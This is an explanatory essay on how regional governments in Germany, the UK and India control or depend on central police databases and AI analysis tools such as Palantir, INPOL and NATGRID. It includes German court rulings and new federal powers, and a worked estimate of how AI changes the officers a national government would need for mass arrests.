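Police in Hesse can search many of their databases at once with hessenDATA, a system that runs on software from the American company Palantir. Blätter, a German political journal, reports that Hesse put it into regular use in 2018 and that North Rhine-Westphalia followed with its own version in May 2022. Bavaria also uses Palantir's software.

Germany's Constitutional Court set limits on such systems on 16 February 2023. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), a summary of the judgment, Hesse's police were using hessenDATA thousands of times a year. Hamburg had a nearly identical law but had never used it. The judges struck down the part of both laws that let police analyse data to prevent future crimes, for these reasons:

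- **Linking data is an intrusion in itself.** It can reveal things about a person that no single database contains.
- **The intrusion grows with the data and methods that the law allows.** The two laws limited neither, so police could have used AI to predict who was dangerous.
- **A power this broad needs an "identifiable danger"** to something as important as life or liberty. Roughly, police must have facts suggesting that a particular person will soon commit a particular kind of serious crime.
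- **A narrower power can have a lower threshold.** One example is a law under which police learn only what they could have found by hand, more slowly.

The judges assessed the laws by what they permitted, even though software for unlimited analysis did not exist in 2023. A German parliament therefore cannot give the police a vague power now and let them use it more widely as AI improves.

The same limits apply to federal laws, so the ruling would hinder a chancellor who wanted to search everyone's records for political opponents. But it protects citizens, not regional governments. The judges struck down laws passed by the Länder, and heise online's *Baden-Württemberg decides on the use of Palantir* reports that the Society for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, has also challenged the rules in Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia and sued Hesse again.

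### Who can switch off access in Germany

Each Land controls its own analysis system. Baden-Württemberg has bought Palantir's software but had not started using it by July 2026. Its government told the Land's parliament that the police keep full control of the data. The interior ministry explains in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einführung der Palantir-Software in der Landesverwaltung Baden-Württemberg* (2026) that police forces exchange information separately, mainly through a national system called INPOL. A Land could therefore shut down its analysis platform without affecting INPOL, and the federal government cannot search the Land's platform at will.

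INPOL is harder to leave. The Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) runs it, and federal law requires Land police to send the BKA the information it needs as the central office for criminal investigation. A Land that stopped would break the law and lose access to other forces' entries, while the BKA would keep what the Land had already sent.

The Länder disagree about Palantir's police software, so the federal government could not easily merge their systems. Hamburg and six other Länder wanted a Bundesrat resolution explicitly rejecting the company but fell short of a majority, according to heise online's *Palantir*. The seven have 26 of the 69 votes. Lower Saxony's interior minister has called the software "unmanageable", according to heise online's *Palantir under pressure*. Bavaria wants to extend its contract (dpa-AFX's *Bayern will Polizeisoftware-Vertrag mit Palantir verlängern* (2026)),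 but Hesse's interior minister is willing to leave Palantir once a rival program improves (Rath's *Umstrittene Polizei-Software* (2026)).

Bavaria's contract has a clause that lets the federation and every Land buy the same software, each deciding for itself. The exception is a nationwide version, which only the federal interior ministry can order, according to a document of the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's parliament. The ministry had not chosen any analysis software for the BKA or the Federal Police by March 2026, according to the Bundesregierung's *Zum möglichen Einsatz der Software der Firma Palantir bei der Bundespolizei* (2026), the federal government's reply to questions from the AfD. In May the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, had still not ruled out Palantir, although security experts advised against it (Joswig (2026), in *Überwachungs-Software Palantir*).

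The federation and the Länder are also building a shared police information system through the P20 programme, and plan to add analysis tools to it in separate modules. Baden-Württemberg now sees this as its best way to stop using Palantir. It would then depend less on an American company but more on a system shared with the federal government. Esposito and Egbert (2026) warn in *Palantir und digitale Souveränität* that a ready-made platform can tie police to one supplier and to the structures that develop around it. A joint government system could have a similar effect, because a Land that wanted to leave after ten years would have to rebuild much of its police IT.

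### New federal powers

In May 2026 the federal government sent the Bundesrat a bill on fighting international terrorism. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse zur Abwehr von Gefahren* (2026) would let the BKA merge and analyse any data it may already access for its work. The BKA could also compare a suspect's photograph with pictures on the internet to identify and locate the person.

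The bill contains some protections. It follows the court's "identifiable danger" threshold and bans decisions that harm someone if they rest only on automated analysis. It also forbids a direct link between the analysis system and civilian registers. But the BKA could query such registers automatically, one search at a time, and add the results. A senior BKA official could order an analysis without a judge's approval, and the powers have no expiry date.

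The Länder had a good opportunity to resist, because the bill's text provides for the Bundesrat's consent. On 12 June the Bundesrat raised no objection to the analysis power, and even asked for Land police to be able to request BKA orders that make telecoms companies preserve data. The federal government refused this request in its July reply (Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse zur Abwehr von Gefahren* (2026)). The Bundesrat also raised no objection to a companion bill on police work in general (Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026)).

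Land governments evidently regard the BKA as a partner, probably with good reason for now. But the powers would still exist under a chancellor they trusted less, and repealing them would take a majority in the Bundestag. In October the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described the analysis powers as planned.

The Federal Police Act has got further. The Bundestag passed it in a final vote on 25 September 2026, after a mishap in an earlier vote (Hausding, *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*, 2026). The bill covers real-time biometric matching, checks without specific grounds and the use of AI (taz, *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*, 2026), and gives the Federal Police powers over detention before deportation (Pforzheimer-Zeitung, *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei*, 2026). Critics told the broadcaster DW that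 tools only Land forces have used until now could spread across the country, and that the law would apply throughout a constitutional challenge, which might take years.

The Bundestag has passed new AI powers for the intelligence services too. Buchheim and Harnisch (2026) argue in *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?* that lawmakers used a sense of urgency to avoid the usual legal requirements. They find it hard to understand why the law controls the foreign and domestic services differently, when the domestic service deserves the stricter control. Regional politicians have particular reason to share this concern, because the domestic service can monitor political parties.

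European law is another constraint. Pfeffer (2026) argues in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that police analysis tools usually count as high-risk AI under the EU's AI Act, which imposes extra duties on the makers and users of such systems. The German federal government says a tool's classification depends on how the police use it. Neither the federal government nor a state government can repeal the Act alone.

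### German offices and online services

A German chancellor who could run public services with software would depend less on Land officials. A 2017 law required the federation, the Länder and local authorities to offer their services online through linked portals. Land or town officials still usually decide the applications, so the national portal alone takes little power from them.

A national system that also makes the decision, however, could remove the need for local offices. In 2025 the federal government planned to centralise online vehicle registration, which local offices now handle. Few people would consider vehicle registration a safeguard of democracy, and a central system would probably be quicker. But each service that no longer needs a local office becomes easier to take away from the Länder, because the Bundesrat can veto new federal branch offices but not a central office.

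Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026) argue in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates* that software used by the police can remove bureaucratic friction that checks state power. Forethought makes the same argument about government in general. Much bureaucratic friction is waste, and people waiting for a benefit or a permit would be glad to lose it. A good test for whether to keep a delay is whether it gives somebody a chance to notice and stop an unlawful order.

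### The United Kingdom

The Home Office runs the Police National Computer and the Police National Database, which hold records from forces across the UK, including Scotland. Police can also use the database to search for a face among millions of custody photographs.

Ministers plan to expand police use of AI in England and Wales. Their January 2026 policing plan included a national AI centre, called Police.AI, and 50 vans, up from 10, that scan passing faces for people on a watchlist. The government expected AI to save six million hours a year, which it equated to 3,000 officers. That is about 2% of the officers in England and Wales.

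Scotland has more control over live facial recognition than Wales does. Police Scotland had not used the technology by late 2025, and it must follow a statutory code on biometric data that a Scottish commissioner oversees. The Scottish Parliament could ban Scottish police from using live facial recognition. South Wales Police pioneered the technology in Britain, and the Welsh Government had no power to stop the force. In 2020 a resident won a case in the Court of Appeal, which ruled that the rules left officers too much discretion.

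Police Scotland could stop adding records to the UK databases, but it would lose useful information if the Home Office cut off its access in return. The UK Parliament could also order it to share its records. Outside policing, Scotland runs its own health service and keeps its own patient records, but it depends more on the UK government for benefits. Scotland's social security agency pays some benefits, relying on data from the UK's work and pensions department, which pays most of the others directly.

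### India

India's Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems links more than 17,000 police stations. State police enter the records, often with software from the central government, and a bureau under the central home ministry keeps a national copy. A state could stop sending new records but could not take back those already copied.

Another national system, NATGRID, lets security agencies and senior state police search databases such as travel and bank records. The Hindu reported in December 2025 that the centre had connected NATGRID to the National Population Register, which holds details of about 1.19 billion residents. Kerala and West Bengal had kept the register from becoming more current by refusing to help update it, but state employees had already collected the older data, and the centre could use it for a new purpose without asking the states again.

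States also have their own AI systems. Telangana's police introduced facial recognition in 2018, and Maharashtra announced in 2025 that about 1,100 police stations would get an AI investigation assistant built with Microsoft. A state government can restrict access to such systems while it remains in office, but under President's Rule the governor would control them.

| | What the region controls | What the centre already holds | Can the region cut off access? |
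|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Land police files and analysis systems; local registers of residents | INPOL; a national register of foreigners | It can close its own analysis system, but federal law requires it to share some records |
| Scotland | Police Scotland's own systems; health records | UK police databases; tax and immigration records | It can limit what it shares, but the UK Parliament can overrule it |
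| Wales | Health and education records | The same UK databases | Not for police data, because policing is not devolved |
| India | State police systems; many welfare and land records | National copies of police records; the Aadhaar identity system | It can withhold new records, but not recover copies or keep control under President's Rule |

Regional governments can also depend on the centre. Many Indian states use Aadhaar, the centre's biometric identity system, to check who should receive subsidised food. If the centre cut off a state's access, ration shops would need another way to check people's identity within days, even if the state controlled its own lists of recipients.

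In Germany, the federation and other Länder may want to withhold data from a Land. If the AfD governed Saxony-Anhalt, its interior minister would oversee a police force connected to INPOL. Restricting that connection could protect sensitive information but would also make it harder for the Land's officers to catch ordinary criminals.

### Which parts of enforcement AI can do

AI's usefulness to a national government depends on the task:

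| Task | What AI can do now | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Match faces and names, and list everyone in a category | Checking uncertain matches |
| Locate | Combine addresses, number plates and camera images | Confirming that the person is there |
| Decide | Sort cases, apply simple rules and draft orders | An accountable official, and usually a judge if the person stays in custody |
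| Arrest | Plan routes and alert nearby officers | Stopping and restraining the person |
| Detain | Allocate places and monitor cameras | Transport, guarding and medical care |
| Run services | Answer questions and process straightforward claims | Teaching, nursing, inspections and difficult cases |

London's Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition 203 times in the year to September 2025. The cameras scanned about three million faces and led to 962 arrests, or roughly five per deployment. The scanning was almost entirely automated, but officers had to stand nearby to stop people. At the same rate, 100,000 arrests would take about 21,000 deployments. Because this method depends on wanted people walking past a camera, a government that wanted to arrest them quickly would have to send officers to their homes.

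Decisions are easier to automate than arrests, though the automated decisions may be wrong. In the 2010s Australia's national government used an automated system to claim back welfare payments, and later had to refund or cancel about 470,000 unlawful debts. It didn't need advanced AI or the states' help, because it already held the tax and benefit records and could send letters. A national executive comes closest to doing without regional staff in tasks that consist of holding data, applying a rule and moving money.

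### A worked example: 100,000 arrests

This table shows how AI could affect the number of officers needed if a national government ordered 100,000 arrests within a month and regional police refused to take part. The hours are assumptions, and nobody has measured them for such an operation.

| Task | Staff-hours per arrest without AI | Staff-hours per arrest with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | 3 | 0.5 |
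| Locate | 4 | 1 |
| Decide and complete paperwork | 5 | 1 |
| Arrest | 5 | 4.5 |
| Transport and hand over for detention | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 9 |

If each officer works 160 hours in the month, the number of officers needed is

officers = arrests × hours per arrest / 160

AI reduces the number of officers the government needs from 12,500 to 5,625. Most of the reduction comes from desk work, which falls from 12 hours to 2.5, while in-person work falls only from 8 hours to 6.5.

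| Central force | Approximate size | Share needed without AI | Share needed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's central armed police | 1,000,000 | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Germany's Federal Police | 55,000 | 23% | 10% |
| UK's National Crime Agency | 5,540 | 226% | 102% |

Central forces have other work to do, so suppose that each can spare a tenth of its staff. India could then carry out the order without AI, and the states' refusal would be unlikely to leave the centre short of officers for an operation of this size. Germany could spare 5,500 people, which is far too few without AI but nearly enough with it. The National Crime Agency would have too few people even with AI. AI therefore makes the biggest difference where the centre has a force of moderate size.

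The British figure is harder to interpret because England has no regional government that could order its police to refuse. If only Scotland resisted, the UK government might seek about 8,000 arrests there, in proportion to Scotland's population. That would take 1,000 officers without AI and 450 with it. The UK government could draw 450 officers from English forces if their chief constables agreed, or if new laws let a minister or a national coordinator compel them.

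### Changing the assumptions

Each row below changes the example in one way:

| Assumption | Hours per arrest | Officers needed for a month |
|---|---|---|
| AI, as in the main example | 9 | 5,625 |
| AI does all the desk work | 6.5 | about 4,060 |
| The region withholds its records, so identifying and locating people take as long as without AI | 14.5 | about 9,060 |
| Strong local resistance, without AI | 120 | 75,000 |
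| Strong local resistance, with AI saving 11 hours | 109 | about 68,100 |
| Capable robots, with one person supervising ten | 3.15 | about 1,970 |

Withholding records from the centre adds back half of the 11 hours that AI had saved. This works only if the centre doesn't already have copies, so Indian states and German Länder would gain less than the table suggests.

The figure of 120 hours comes from a rough calculation about Minnesota. The US government sent about 3,000 officers there in its immigration operation and reported around 4,000 arrests over roughly two months. If half of them were present on average and each worked 160 hours a month, an arrest took 120 staff-hours. The officers had other tasks too, so the figure is only a guide. They already used facial recognition on their phones, so the figure may already include some of the saving from AI.

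Local resistance therefore affects the result much more than AI does. Crowds, a lack of local guides and the need to protect officers add hours of in-person work, which today's AI does little to reduce. A regional government that withholds its help has less influence if residents support the arrests or are too frightened to protest.

A government could also carry out the original order over a year instead of a month, which would require only about 1,040 officers without AI and 470 with it. A patient executive could do much of this work with existing technology. But the region would then have more time to go to court and warn the people affected.

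The robot row is much more speculative. It assumes machines that can enter a home, restrain someone without serious injury and drive the person to a detention centre. No police force arrests people this way today. If each robot worked 480 hours a month and did the 6.5 hours of in-person work for each arrest, the government would need about 1,350 of them, plus people to supervise them and do the remaining desk work. If such machines became cheap and reliable, regional police could no longer protect people just by refusing to take part. They would have to stop the robots, which is closer to fighting.

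Detention would remain a problem. If the government held each person for ten days and spread arrests evenly over the month, it would need about 33,000 places at a time. Germany has fewer than a thousand places for people awaiting deportation, and the Länder run the ordinary prisons. Indian states also run their own prisons, which held more than 500,000 people in 2023 but had space for only about 440,000. A national government would have to build camps, take over prisons or release many of the people it had arrested.

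German judges would also have to rule on more than 3,000 detentions a day. The Basic Law requires a judge to decide by the end of the day after an arrest, and most judges who would hear these cases work for the Länder. AI could prepare the files, but a government that let software replace the judge would openly break the constitution.

Carrying out a single operation is also much easier than replacing regional police permanently. Germany's Land forces employ about 280,000 people. If AI reduced all their work by the same proportion as in the main example, from 20 hours to 9, it would still take 126,000 people, more than twice as many as the Federal Police employs. In India, the same reduction would leave work for about 945,000 officers, nearly as many as the central armed police have, most of whom have no training in everyday policing. The British estimate, that AI will save work equal to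 about 2% of officers, suggests that reductions this large are not close.

### AI in regional hands

Regional governments can also use AI, and its best use may be checking the centre's work. Before the 2026 election in West Bengal, the draft voter roll left out about 5.8 million names. If each name took ten minutes to check by hand, about 6,000 people would need a month to check them all. If AI could compare the missing names with the state's ration and health records and leave one in twenty for a person to examine, about 300 people could finish in a month. A state that found many living residents among the deleted names could take the evidence to court before the vote.

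Such an audit works only because the state has its own records. If the audit relied on the same national database as the Election Commission, it would probably make the same mistakes. Separate regional records are expensive and often untidy, but they let someone outside the national government check its claims.

Forethought recommends that legislatures and courts adopt AI so that they can oversee governments that use it. Regional governments could also use AI to check central government's grants, contracts and new regulations. A small Land or a Welsh department could use it to read every draft rule from the centre and find those that would reduce regional powers, which few have the staff to do now. This would be especially useful for spotting technical changes that few people protest about.

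AI should also help regions sue the central government. Their lawyers could prepare a case in days, but judges would still need time to hear it. Bihar's assembly waited four and a half months for a ruling, and faster drafting would have shortened that delay only slightly. If the central government's lawyers use the same tools, judges may have more pages to read from both sides.

Running services without the national government is harder. Schleswig-Holstein has moved most of its administration from Microsoft's office software to open-source programs, which no single company can withdraw. A region could likewise use an open-weight AI model, whose files anyone can download and run. It would still need suitable computers, skilled staff and security updates, and its model might be weaker than the national government's.

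Buying AI from a large company is easier but riskier. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, because of European sanctions, and restored them after Nayara sued. A national government could put similar pressure on a supplier that wanted to keep its much larger national contracts. Martin Kirsch, a board member of a German police association, told Blätter that nobody knows whether someone will soon use the dependence on Palantir as leverage. Kelber (2026), in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat*, argues that such systems shift power from citizens to the state and from the state to private companies, and calls for open systems that independent experts can inspect.

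A region that waits for a dispute with the centre before looking for another supplier will probably be too late, because changing supplier takes much longer than most political crises last. Baden-Württemberg decided in 2025 not to renew its five-year Palantir contract and to exclude the company's AI products, and aims to have a European replacement by 2030. Its interior ministry says that no rival product met all of the police's needs and that building one would take several years. France's domestic intelligence service is also replacing Palantir, whose contract runs until 2028.

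Even a region with reliable suppliers would have fewer officials able to refuse orders if it automated its administration. Papen's appointees in Prussia depended on thousands of officials, some of whom could have refused. If software had run Prussia's offices, a new commissioner might have needed little more than the administrator's password to control them. A regional government can reduce this danger by requiring several officials to approve major changes to its systems and by keeping enough experienced staff to run essential services without those systems.
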